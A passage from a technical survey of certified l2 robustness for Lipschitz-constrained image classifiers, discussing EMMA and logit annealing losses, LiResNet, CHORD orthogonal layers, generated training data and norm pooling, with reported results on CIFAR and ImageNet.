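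In the example, κ is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 for class 2 and 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 for class 3. Both are below 0.282, so EMMA adds 0.2 to the score of class 2 and 0.1 to the score of class 3. All three scores are now 2.0, so the true class has a probability of one third and the loss is ln 3, about 1.10.

The gradient must treat ε̃_i as a constant. Otherwise f_i + ε̃_i · K_yi would simplify to f_y, and the rival's score f_i would contribute no gradient. With ε̃_i held constant, gradient descent can raise f_y, lower f_i or lower K_yi.

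Every rival class that the network beats but cannot yet certify against adds exactly as much to the softmax denominator as the true class does, whether the certified radius against it is almost zero or just short of ε. If all 999 rivals on ImageNet are in this position, the loss is ln 1,000, about 6.91, the same as for a network that gives every class the same score. If only one rival remains uncertified and the others are far behind, the loss is close to ln 2, about 0.69.

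The loss curve can stay flat during training even as the certificates improve. If the scores in the example improve to 2.05, 1.8 and 1.85, the two radii grow to 0.25 and 0.10, but the loss is still ln 3. Certified accuracy is therefore a better guide to progress.

The two losses also differ in how sensitive they are to the quantities in the example. The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to each quantity.

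| Quantity | GloRo cross-entropy | EMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Score of class 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Score of class 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| K_12 | 0 | 0.067 |
| K_13 | 0.104 | 0.017 |

EMMA pushes both rivals' scores down equally. It pushes each Lipschitz bound down harder when the radius already achieved against that rival is larger, so it pushes less on K_13, where the image is close to the boundary, than on K_12. An image that the network barely classifies correctly therefore does little to lower the network's Lipschitz bounds.

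The loss keeps penalizing a rival after it is certified. A rival whose raised score is 0.1 below f_y still counts 0.90 times as much as an uncertified one, and this weight falls to 0.1 at a gap of 2.3. As the gaps widen, training gradually shifts its focus to other rivals and images.

### Why a fixed margin underfits

A simpler way to cover every rival is to add the full ε · K_yi to each of them from the beginning:

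loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε · K_yi) ].

Hu and colleagues call this the fixed-margin loss and compare it to the loss that Tsuzuku and colleagues used. In the example, the fixed-margin loss raises the logit of class 2 to 2.082 and that of class 3 to 2.465, giving a loss of 1.30. Its derivatives with respect to K_12 and K_13 sum to 0.21, compared with 0.08 for EMMA.

The difference is largest early in training, when all scores are nearly equal. Every κ_i is then close to zero, so EMMA puts almost no pressure on the Lipschitz bounds. The fixed-margin loss puts full pressure on them before the network can tell the classes apart. The easiest way to reduce that loss is to make the whole network flatter, which leaves it less capacity to learn the classes.

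Hu and colleagues found that models trained this way underfit unless trained with weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius. With those changes, the networks instead overfitted, and their robustness carried over less well to new images. The gap between clean and certified accuracy was notably larger than with EMMA, and overall performance was worse. They give no figures for these runs, so the size of these differences is unknown.

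### What EMMA gains on 10, 100 and 200 classes

Hu and colleagues also used GloRo-TRADES to train the 12-block ConvNet and LiResNet from the comparison of residual blocks. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in percent.

| Dataset (classes) | Network | GloRo-TRADES | EMMA | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | ConvNet | 71.7 / 58.8 | 72.5 / 59.2 | +0.4 |
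| CIFAR-10 (10) | LiResNet | 79.6 / 66.2 | 80.4 / 66.3 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ConvNet | 53.4 / 34.0 | 50.6 / 35.0 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | LiResNet | 57.8 / 37.3 | 54.2 / 37.8 | +0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | ConvNet | 42.2 / 26.6 | 40.0 / 27.4 | +0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | LiResNet | 45.8 / 28.8 | 43.6 / 30.3 | +1.5 |

For LiResNet the gain rises with the number of classes, as expected from the argument about changing rivals, but for the ConvNet it is larger on 100 classes than on 200. The paper gives a second figure for LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, 30.0%, which would make the gain 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues average their results over several runs but don't report the spread, so the 0.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 may be noise.

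EMMA lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With LiResNet on CIFAR-100, it raises the share of correctly classified images that are also certified from 65% to 70%, but the network classifies fewer images correctly. EMMA therefore gains robustness at the expense of accuracy, a balance that the weight λ controls in GloRo-TRADES. Hu and colleagues publish one GloRo-TRADES result per network, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two losses a different λ would close.

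The comparison covers at most 200 classes. Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only with EMMA, so EMMA's advantage on 1,000 classes is extrapolated from gains of about one point on smaller datasets. The mechanism makes this plausible, but nobody knows how large the advantage is.

### From 100 to 1,000 classes

Hu and colleagues tested how the number of classes affects certified training on ImageNet. They shuffled the 1,000 classes and built ten nested subsets from the first 100, the first 200 and so on up to the full set. On each subset they trained a LiResNet with EMMA at ε = 1 and measured clean accuracy and certified accuracy at that radius. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary LiResNet with cross-entropy and no robustness requirement.

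When the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by about 10 points. The robust network's clean and certified accuracy each fell by about 30 points, even with a loss designed for many classes.

Hu and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. Images certified with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, so each new class adds boundaries that must keep their distance from real images, which becomes harder as classes are added. An ordinary network can run a boundary close to images of both classes without losing accuracy. The robust network's clean accuracy falls just as far as its certified accuracy, so the drop reflects more wrong predictions and not only missing proofs.

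The experiment does not measure how much worse GloRo-TRADES would have done, because every robust network in it used EMMA. The network size also stayed the same while the number of classes grew tenfold, and a larger network might have lost less. The subsets do keep image size and photo source constant, unlike the comparison between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Part of the difficulty comes from ImageNet's labels. Some photographs are mislabelled, and many others show several objects although only one label counts as correct. Hu and colleagues point out that demanding a wide margin for a single label on such a picture makes little sense. As an alternative, they mention robust top-k accuracy, which accepts a prediction if the true class stays among the k highest scores.

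### Last-layer normalization

A large number of classes also causes trouble in the final linear layer. Networks built from orthogonal layers used to make this layer orthogonal too, so every class's weight vector w_i had length 1 and was perpendicular to the others. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, explain why this slows learning. Because the vectors' lengths are fixed, training can only turn a class's vector to raise that class's score. With 1,000 classes, that vector must stay perpendicular to 999 others, so they have to turn as well, and the network loses some of what it had learned about their classes.

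The certificate that divides each margin by its own K_ji does not need perpendicular vectors, since ‖w_j − w_i‖ can be computed for any pair. Singla and colleagues first left the last layer unconstrained, but the vectors grew long and the certified radii shrank. They then used last-layer normalization, which rescales every vector to length 1 before computing the scores and lets it point in any direction. The distance ‖w_j − w_i‖ can then be anything from 0 to 2, compared with √2 for perpendicular unit vectors.

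Making all the weight vectors ten times longer does not change the radius, because every margin and every K_ji also becomes ten times larger (provided the constants added to the scores scale too). Long vectors probably do harm during training. They increase the differences between scores, so cross-entropy approaches zero while the image is still close to a boundary, leaving little gradient to move that boundary further away. Fixing the length of the vectors prevents this.

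Singla and colleagues tested the change on eight networks of 5 to 40 orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-100 it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.7 to 4.7 points. The largest gain came with 15 layers, where certified accuracy rose from 28.8% to 33.5% and clean accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7%. On CIFAR-10 they saw no significant gain, which is what we would expect if the problem comes from the number of classes.

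Last-layer normalization, unlike EMMA, raised both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-100. LiResNet uses it, as does BRONet, a later network that builds most of its layers from a new kind of orthogonal convolution. Neither network's paper reports an ImageNet run without it. The gain may be smaller for a network like LiResNet, because the CIFAR-100 baseline had an orthogonal last layer, which GloRo training does not require.

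### Logit annealing: when to stop enlarging a margin

Cross-entropy produces little gradient for an image once the network is confident about it. Singla and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because the network might still be able to enlarge the margin. They subtracted a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for every correctly classified image, which rewards a larger radius however large it already is. Combined with a new activation function, this certificate regularization raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 by 5.0 to 8.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

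*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces BRONet, takes the opposite view. It argues that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin, so training should stop trying to enlarge margins that are already adequate. It also finds practical faults in certificate regularization, whose gradient jumps at the point where an image becomes correctly classified and grows without limit as the network becomes certain. The easiest images in a batch can therefore dominate the update.

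They support the capacity argument with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

average ramp loss on the training set ≥ P_e − 2ℜ − 3 · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here P_e is the probability that the network misclassifies a new image, and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well networks of a given type can fit random labels. If ℜ is small, the training loss cannot fall far below the error rate on new images, so some training images must keep small margins. Lai and colleagues show that ℜ is at most L/τ times the average ℓ2 norm of an input image, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A small L therefore appears to force a high minimum training loss.

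That last bound is too loose to settle the matter. A CIFAR image whose values are all about 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, so with L = 1 and τ = 1 the bound on ℜ is about 28. The complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no lower limit. The theorem illustrates the idea but does not prove that networks of practical size lack capacity. Better evidence comes from experiments by Lai and colleagues, in which no training image reached a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the weight on certificate regularization.

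Their logit annealing loss is

loss = −T · (1 − p_t)^β · log(p_t), with p = softmax((z − ξ · y) / T).

The vector z holds the scores, y is the label written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and p_t is the probability of the true class. The offset ξ lowers the true class's score, which has the same effect as raising every other class's score by ξ. The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences between scores. Brau and colleagues describe cross-entropy with this offset and temperature as an established loss for Lipschitz networks. Lai and colleagues add the factor (1 − p_t)^β, adapted from focal loss, which shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident in the true class.

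They set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, these values give the following losses.

| Margin of the true class | p_t | Loss without the annealing factor | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 2.05 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

At a margin of 2, the image has almost no influence on training. Without the factor, its loss would still be a quarter of what it was at a margin of 0.

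BRONet still needs EMMA alongside logit annealing because its first few layers are not orthogonal and training has to limit their Lipschitz bounds. EMMA raises the scores of the competing classes as before, and the logit annealing formula then replaces plain cross-entropy. The offset in that formula resembles the fixed margin that caused underfitting in LiResNet, but it does not multiply any Lipschitz bound, so the network cannot reduce it by lowering those bounds.

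The table compares the same networks with and without logit annealing. Each cell gives the percentage without it, then with it.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 57.1 → 57.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 10.1 → 12.1 |
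| ImageNet | BRONet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 25.8 → 27.9 | 17.5 → 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 | 25.1 → 26.7 | 16.9 → 18.7 |

At 36/255, logit annealing makes little difference to certified accuracy on the CIFAR sets and adds 1.2 to 2.1 points on the two sets with more classes. On ImageNet the gain grows with the radius. Clean accuracy also rises slightly in every row, while EMMA lowered it on 100 and 200 classes. When Lai and colleagues added 2 million generated images to the ImageNet training set, logit annealing still raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 38.4% to 39.4%.

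It is less clear that annealing causes the improvement. Lai and colleagues tried annealing strengths of β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network of 10 orthogonal layers. As β grew, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and at 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%. They did not publish a run with β = 0, which would leave only the offset and the temperature. Plain cross-entropy scored 34.1% at 36/255 on a network of this kind, so most of the improvement was already present at β = 1, the weakest annealing they tried.

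If all 999 rival classes trail by the same amount, the true class must lead by about 7.2 to reach a probability of 0.5, compared with 2 when there is one rival. At p_t = 0.01 the annealing factor is still 0.95. Many ImageNet images may therefore spend most of training at probabilities where the factor barely changes the loss, in which case the offset and temperature would account for the gain. Lai and colleagues do not publish the distribution of p_t on ImageNet, which would settle the question.

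Measurements on CIFAR-100 support the claim that logit annealing spreads margins more evenly than certificate regularization. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization raised the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing raised it only to 0.080. Certificate regularization increased the radii more for images that already had large radii than for the typical image.

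No published ImageNet run uses logit annealing without EMMA, so nobody has compared the two as alternatives. The nearest evidence is the last row of the table, which shows a gain of 1.3 points at 36/255 and most likely compares EMMA alone with EMMA plus logit annealing. Lai and colleagues do not name the baseline's loss, but they reproduced LiResNet in their own training setting and describe EMMA as the regularization method LiResNet introduced.

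The comparison also stops at a radius of 108/255, about 0.42, so it does not cover ε = 1. Lai and colleagues describe their gains at larger radii as less consistent. They chose T, ξ and β on CIFAR-100 and used the same values on ImageNet, so the settings may not suit 1,000 classes or a larger radius. Hu and colleagues credit the gains of the later LipNeXt, which does not depend on a new loss, to how it trains orthogonal weights and to a replacement for convolutions.

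## Assembling and training the network on 224-pixel images

The ImageNet model that Hu and colleagues built from linear residual blocks has four parts. A stem turns the image into a grid of features, a backbone of 12 blocks processes the grid, a neck condenses it into one vector, and a head scores the 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to scores

The stem is a convolution with a 14 × 14 kernel, a stride of 14 and no padding, so it cuts the 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and multiplies each by the same matrix. A patch holds 14 · 14 · 3 = 588 values, and the network has 588 channels, so the matrix is square and need not discard any information. Hu and colleagues do not explain why they chose this width. With 512 channels, the width of their largest CIFAR network, the stem would map at least 76 directions in every patch to zero, and two images that differed only in those directions would receive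 identical scores whatever the later layers did.

The patches do not overlap, so the Lipschitz constant of the stem is the norm of its 588 × 588 matrix. The ImageNet stem keeps the number of values the same, while the stems for the smaller datasets use overlapping kernels and expand the image. For example, a CIFAR image grows from 3,072 values to 131,072 when the network has 512 channels.

| Stage | Operation | Output | Number of values |
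|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Stem | 14 × 14 convolution, stride 14 | 16 × 16 × 588 | 150,528 |
| Backbone | 12 linear residual blocks | 16 × 16 × 588 | 150,528 |
| Neck, first layer | 4 × 4 convolution, stride 4 | 4 × 4 × 1,176 | 18,816 |
| Neck, second layer | dense layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Head | linear classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A MinMax activation follows the stem, each block and the neck's convolution, and keeps the number of values the same. The head uses last-layer normalization, which gives every class vector length 1.

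All the compression happens after the backbone. The dense layer has 4,096 outputs, less than 3% of the number of values in the image. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs always discards some input directions, so the neck has to learn to keep the differences between images that separate the classes and discard the others.

The published description of the neck does not match the reported size of the network. With 1,176 channels after the neck's convolution, the model would have about 130 million weights, 77 million of them in the dense layer, but Hu and colleagues report 86 million in total. Using 588 output channels gives 85.8 million, and the same change reproduces the sizes they report for their CIFAR networks. A rebuilt model should probably use 588 channels, which reduces the dense layer's input from 18,816 values to 9,408. The neck would still hold about half of the network's weights.

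### The training recipe

Hu and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) with 1,024 images per batch, using eight Nvidia A100 processors. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so they made roughly 500,000 weight updates. Their CIFAR runs lasted 800 epochs but made only about 156,000 updates, because those datasets have 50,000 training images each. Large batches suit GloRo training because the Lipschitz bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation covers every image a processor handles in a step.

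The optimizer is NAdam, a variant of Adam with look-ahead (Nesterov) momentum. The learning rate rises to 0.001 over the first 20 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve. Small early steps matter more here than in ordinary training because the network's Lipschitz bound is a product over layers. If one update raises the bound of each of the 12 blocks by 5%, the product rises by 80%, and every certified radius shrinks by almost half unless the margins also grow.

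The Lookahead wrapper keeps a second, slower copy of the weights. Every few updates, it moves the slow copy halfway toward the current weights and continues training from there, which damps oscillation. Hu and colleagues did not publish a LiResNet run without Lookahead. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that removing a version of it from LipNeXt lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. The benefit to LiResNet may be smaller, because in LipNeXt Lookahead also steadies an approximate update rule that LiResNet does not use.

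The radius ε in the loss changes during training. At epoch t of T it is

ε_train(t) = (0.1 + 1.9 · min(2t/T, 1)) · ε,

where ε = 36/255 is the radius used for testing. On ImageNet the training radius starts at 0.014, passes the test radius of 0.141 around epoch 95 and reaches 0.282 at epoch 200, where it stays.

Increasing ε_train gradually protects the network's capacity. ε_train caps the radius that determines how strongly EMMA penalizes large Lipschitz bounds. At the first epoch, the cap is a twentieth of its final value, so the network can learn to distinguish classes before the loss strongly favors a flatter function. EMMA already applies a weaker penalty to images with small margins, so the ramp is a second safeguard against losing capacity.

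Training up to twice the test radius allows for margins that tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. A network trained for exactly 36/255 would leave many test images just short of that radius. Hu and colleagues give no runs that vary the factor of two. In later work, Hu, Leino and colleagues raised the maximum to 108/255 to report results at that radius. Lai and colleagues used 72/255 on ImageNet and 108/255 on CIFAR. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson set the maximum at 1.5 times the test radius and trained separate ImageNet networks for 36/255 and for 1. Differences between models' scores at 36/255 may therefore come partly from the radius each was trained for.

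### Underfitting and robust overfitting

Lipschitz training can underfit or overfit, and the remedy for one makes the other worse. An underfitted network has low clean and certified accuracy even on its training images, and its test curves run close to its training curves. Hu, Leino and colleagues note that the LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels lacked the capacity to overfit even CIFAR-10. The remedies for underfitting are a larger network, weaker data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) or a smaller training radius.

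In robust overfitting, certified accuracy keeps rising on the training set but stalls or falls on test images. Clean test accuracy can keep improving at the same time. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 without extra data, growing the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Certified accuracy at 36/255 still rose, from 71.2% to 73.2%, so someone who tracked only that radius would have missed the problem.

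These curves are harder to interpret while ε_train is rising, because the loss may go up even though the network has not become worse. This happens when a rival class already certified at the old radius falls short of the new one. Certified accuracy at the fixed test radius avoids this problem, and epochs are easiest to compare in the second half of training.

Hu and colleagues found Tiny-ImageNet easy to overfit, so they added Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, to the cropping, flipping and random distortions they used on CIFAR. They do not list their augmentation for ImageNet. Lai and colleagues removed weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting that pulls weights toward zero, because it hurt their ImageNet model. This suggests that underfitting is the main difficulty at 224 pixels, although neither group reports training accuracy on ImageNet.

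### Eight more layers after the neck

Enlarging LiResNet's backbone helped little. Going from 64 to 512 channels multiplied the backbone's weights by 64 but raised certified accuracy by only about two points on each of the three small datasets. More depth also stopped helping. Hu, Leino and colleagues instead added capacity with eight dense layers between the neck and the head, each with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs.

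They made each of these layers orthogonal by construction. The learned parameter is an unconstrained square matrix V, and every training step converts it into an orthogonal matrix W:

1. Add the identity: A = I + V.
2. Multiply A by its own transpose: S = A · Aᵀ.
3. Find the lower triangular matrix L for which L · Lᵀ = S. This is the Cholesky decomposition, which exists and is unique as long as A is invertible.
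4. Solve L · W = A for W, which is quick because L is triangular.

The result is orthogonal because W · Wᵀ = L⁻¹ · (A · Aᵀ) · (L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹ · L · Lᵀ · (L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. The Gram–Schmidt process gives the same matrix. It goes through the rows of A in order, subtracts from each row its projection onto the earlier ones and rescales it to length 1. The Cholesky method is faster and more numerically stable.

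For a small example, let V have 0.75 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then

A = [[1, 0.75], [0, 1]], S = [[1.5625, 0.75], [0.75, 1]], L = [[1.25, 0], [0.6, 0.8]],

and solving for W gives [[0.8, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.8]], a rotation by about 37 degrees. If V is zero, W is the identity and the layer passes its input on unchanged. Adding I in the first step thus does for these layers what the skip path does for a linear residual block, and Hu, Leino and colleagues say that it makes a stack of them easier to train. They call the result a Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense layer, or CHORD. They also used the Cholesky construction, without the added identity, for the rectangular matrices of the neck. There it produces rows of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other, so the norm is 1 although the matrix still erases some directions.

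### Why dense layers helped when more blocks did not

Hu, Leino and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the product bound gets looser with every block in the backbone, whereas an orthogonal matrix preserves length in every direction and adds no looseness. If a MinMax activation follows each dense layer, a small change in the input keeps its length through the eight layers. The computed bound of 1 is then exact for this part of the network, however many layers it has.

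The second reason is that large dense layers tend to overfit in ordinary networks, whereas a network with a tightly controlled Lipschitz constant can use the extra weights without overfitting. Dense layers also take little computation to apply. In the ImageNet model, a residual block has 3.1 million weights and uses each at 256 grid positions, for about 800 million multiplications per image, while a CHORD layer has 4.2 million weights and uses each once. The CHORD layer's main computation is orthogonalizing its matrix, which happens once per update and does not depend on image size. Because the matrix is orthogonal, its weights have only about 2.1 million degrees of freedom.

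The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR at a radius of 36/255 as Hu, Leino and colleagues changed the network. Every run also trained on generated images, produced the same way as in 2023.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| With 8 spatial MLPs after the last block | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| With a spatial MLP after every block | 70.3% | 41.7% |
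| With 8 ordinary dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| With 16 ordinary dense layers | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| With 8 ordinary dense layers and a Cholesky neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| With 8 CHORD layers and a Cholesky neck | 75.6% | 46.5% |

A spatial MLP is the fixed, learned mixing of positions that replaced attention in the Transformer experiment. Here it is a 256 × 256 matrix that acts on the grid positions of every channel, with an added identity as in a linear residual block. It barely helped, even when Hu, Leino and colleagues split the channels into as many as 32 groups with a separate matrix for each. A single matrix has only 65,536 weights, but 32 have about 2.1 million, nearly as many as a convolution in this backbone, so a shortage of weights cannot be the whole explanation.

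On CIFAR-10, adding dense layers that were not yet orthogonal brought 3.4 points, and the two Cholesky steps together brought another 2.2. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary dense layers brought 2.1 points and the Cholesky steps 2.9. The exactness of the bound is therefore only part of the reason dense layers work. Doubling the number of dense layers to 16 added less than half a point.

A second experiment changed only the method of controlling the eight layers. CHORD reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on CIFAR-100. The matrix exponential, another way of building an orthogonal matrix, did equally well on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points worse on CIFAR-100. Ordinary dense layers under GloRo training reached 77.0% and 48.2%. They did poorly early on and overtook the SLL layers only after 300 to 600 epochs, because the loss has to push them toward orthogonality gradually. Power iteration gives a less reliable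 signal for this when the vectors are long, as in a layer of 2,048 units. An epoch took 32.4 seconds with CHORD, 37.8 with the Cayley transform and 51.2 with the matrix exponential.

The dense layers helped mainly when combined with extra data. Without generated images, the redesigned network certified 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for the original LiResNet. With generated images, the advantage grew from 2.3 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.7 to 5.0 on CIFAR-100. The redesigned network was also trained for a larger radius, which may have lowered its certified accuracy at 36/255 in both comparisons. Hu, Leino and colleagues ran none of these ablations on ImageNet, where they introduced the dense layers and the generated images together.

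### Generating extra training images

Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images, and a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images resembling its training set, can generate many more. Hu and colleagues trained one, the improved DDPM, on each of the three small datasets and generated a million images per dataset, choosing the class of each image so that it came with a label. Each batch held 256 real and 256 generated images, and they did not apply the strongest augmentation to the generated ones. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy by about three points on each dataset. Hu and colleagues left out ImageNet because earlier work on defences without certificates had found diminishing returns there.

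Hu, Leino and colleagues refined the procedure in three ways:

- **Generator:** They switched to the elucidating diffusion model, or EDM, whose CIFAR-10 images are statistically closer to real ones. Its FID, a measure of that distance, is 1.79, compared with 3.27 for the earlier generator.
- **Filter:** A separate classifier scored each generated image by the probability it gave to the intended label, and they dropped the lowest-scoring 20%.
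- **Mixture:** Each batch of 1,024 held 256 real and 768 generated images, a ratio of 1 to 3.

With equal numbers of real and generated images, the better generator raised certified accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The filter added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces an image of the wrong class because there are 100 classes. The mixing ratio mattered as much as the generator or the filter. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255 for the CHORD network with filtered EDM images.

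| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only real | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Only generated | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Training on generated images alone beats training on real ones alone by more than six points on CIFAR-10. The larger number of generated images must be part of the reason, but the filter that selects them also relies on outside data. Although the diffusion model is trained only on the original training set, the classifier that scores its images is a large ResNeXt network pretrained on 940 million other images. Hu, Leino and colleagues then fitted its last layer to each dataset.

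For ImageNet, Hu, Leino and colleagues say that they generated 2 million images with guided diffusion, which steers each sample toward its class, and otherwise used the same settings as for CIFAR. They do not name the model or give the guidance strength, and they describe the scoring classifier only for the three small datasets. Lai and colleagues generated 2 million 512 × 512-pixel images with EDM2, a successor to EDM, using its recommended script with autoguidance, which steers the model away from the output of a weaker version of itself. Their batches held 512 real and 512 generated images. They mention no filter for ImageNet.

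The two million generated images are a modest supplement for ImageNet, at about 1.6 times the size of the real training set. The set that Lai and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 4 million generated images, 80 times the size of the real one. The ImageNet network trains for 400 passes through the real images, with one generated image for each real one, so it uses each generated image about 250 times. The CIFAR-10 network trains for 800 passes with three generated images for each real one, and uses each about 30 times. A larger generated set might therefore help more on ImageNet, but neither group tested one.

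In the CHORD paper, Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their account, a Lipschitz network wastes capacity on memorizing outliers and images close to a class boundary, and a larger share of easy images frees that capacity for wide margins. As evidence, they note that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson instead attribute the benefit to reduced robust overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network had lost certified accuracy at radius 108/255 as it grew to 256 million weights. Generated data raised that accuracy from 43.3% to 54.9%, and a network twice the size reached 55.8%.

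Both explanations can be true, each for networks of a different size. If the first is right, even a network too small to overfit should benefit from generated images. This fits the ImageNet results, where Lai and colleagues also got higher certified accuracy from generated images. A direct test would mix in equally easy real images, but none of these papers reports one.

### Replacing the learned neck with ℓ2-norm pooling

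The neck's first layer takes a 4 × 4 block of grid positions with 588 channels, or 9,408 values, and reduces it to 588 or 1,176 numbers. Because the layer's matrix has norm 1, it can preserve length along at most one sixteenth or one eighth of the directions. A difference between two images that was spread evenly over all directions would keep only 25% or 35% of its length. Training aligns the layer with the useful directions, so the actual shrinkage is smaller, but any shrinkage reduces the margin while the Lipschitz bound stays at 1.

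For BRONet on ImageNet, Lai and colleagues replaced this convolution with ℓ2-norm pooling. Within each block of grid positions, and separately for each channel, it outputs the square root of the sum of the squared values. This has no weights, and the output as a whole has exactly the same length as the input. It is also 1-Lipschitz. If a and b are the values of one channel in one block for two different images, the triangle inequality gives

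|‖a‖ − ‖b‖| ≤ ‖a − b‖,

and adding up the squares over all blocks and channels extends this to the whole grid. The gradient with respect to a is a/‖a‖, which has length 1 wherever a is not zero, so the layer does not weaken the training signal either.

The pooling layer preserves the length of its input but can shrink the distance between two inputs. For example, if a channel's values in a block of four positions are (3, 0, 0, 0) for one input and (0, 3, 0, 0) for another, both pool to 3, although the inputs are 4.24 apart. The layer discards a feature's sign and its position within the block. Position within a small block often matters little for recognizing an object, so this loss may be acceptable.

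With the logit annealing loss already in use, the change raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 47.8% to 48.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.6% to 37.1%. Certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255 rose by only 0.1 points, which can't be distinguished from chance because Lai and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. They kept the learned convolution for the smaller datasets.

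The BRONet neck also has to shrink a larger grid. Its orthogonal convolutions pad the grid with zeros, and removing the padding afterwards loses some of the signal's norm, so Lai and colleagues keep the padding on ImageNet. Each 3 × 3 convolution then adds two rows and two columns, so eight of them would turn a 16 × 16 grid into a 32 × 32 grid. The pooling uses a larger stride to compensate.

LipNeXt pools over the whole grid at once and sends the result straight to the classifier, without a learned neck or extra dense layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson explain that their optimizer works on square orthogonal matrices, while a layer that reduces the number of values is rectangular. They did not publish a comparison run with a learned neck. A LipNeXt with 4,096 channels passes 4,096 values to its classifier, as many as the original LiResNet neck did. Because the pooling discards position, any information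 the classifier uses about where a feature lies must already be in the channels, and LipNeXt adds a learned position signal to the grid in every block.

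## Keeping the Lipschitz bound tight at a bearable cost

The networks described so far all need a Lipschitz bound that stays close to the true constant through hundreds of thousands of weight updates. Maintaining the bound takes computation at every update, and the methods' memory and time requirements differ so much that they have often determined how many layers a network could have.

### Three places to put the constraint

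Brau and colleagues classify Lipschitz networks by whether training applies the constraint in the loss, in the formula that produces the weights, or in the rule that updates them.

GloRo training includes the Lipschitz bound in the loss, and LiResNet does the same. The loss contains the margin bound K_yi, which includes the product ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ of the norms of all layers below the head. Power iteration estimates each norm ‖W‖ as ‖Wv‖ by repeating the update v ← WᵀWv / ‖WᵀWv‖. One iteration takes only about as much compute as passing two more images through the layer, whatever the batch size. However, the product is tight only if training happens to make the layers nearly orthogonal.

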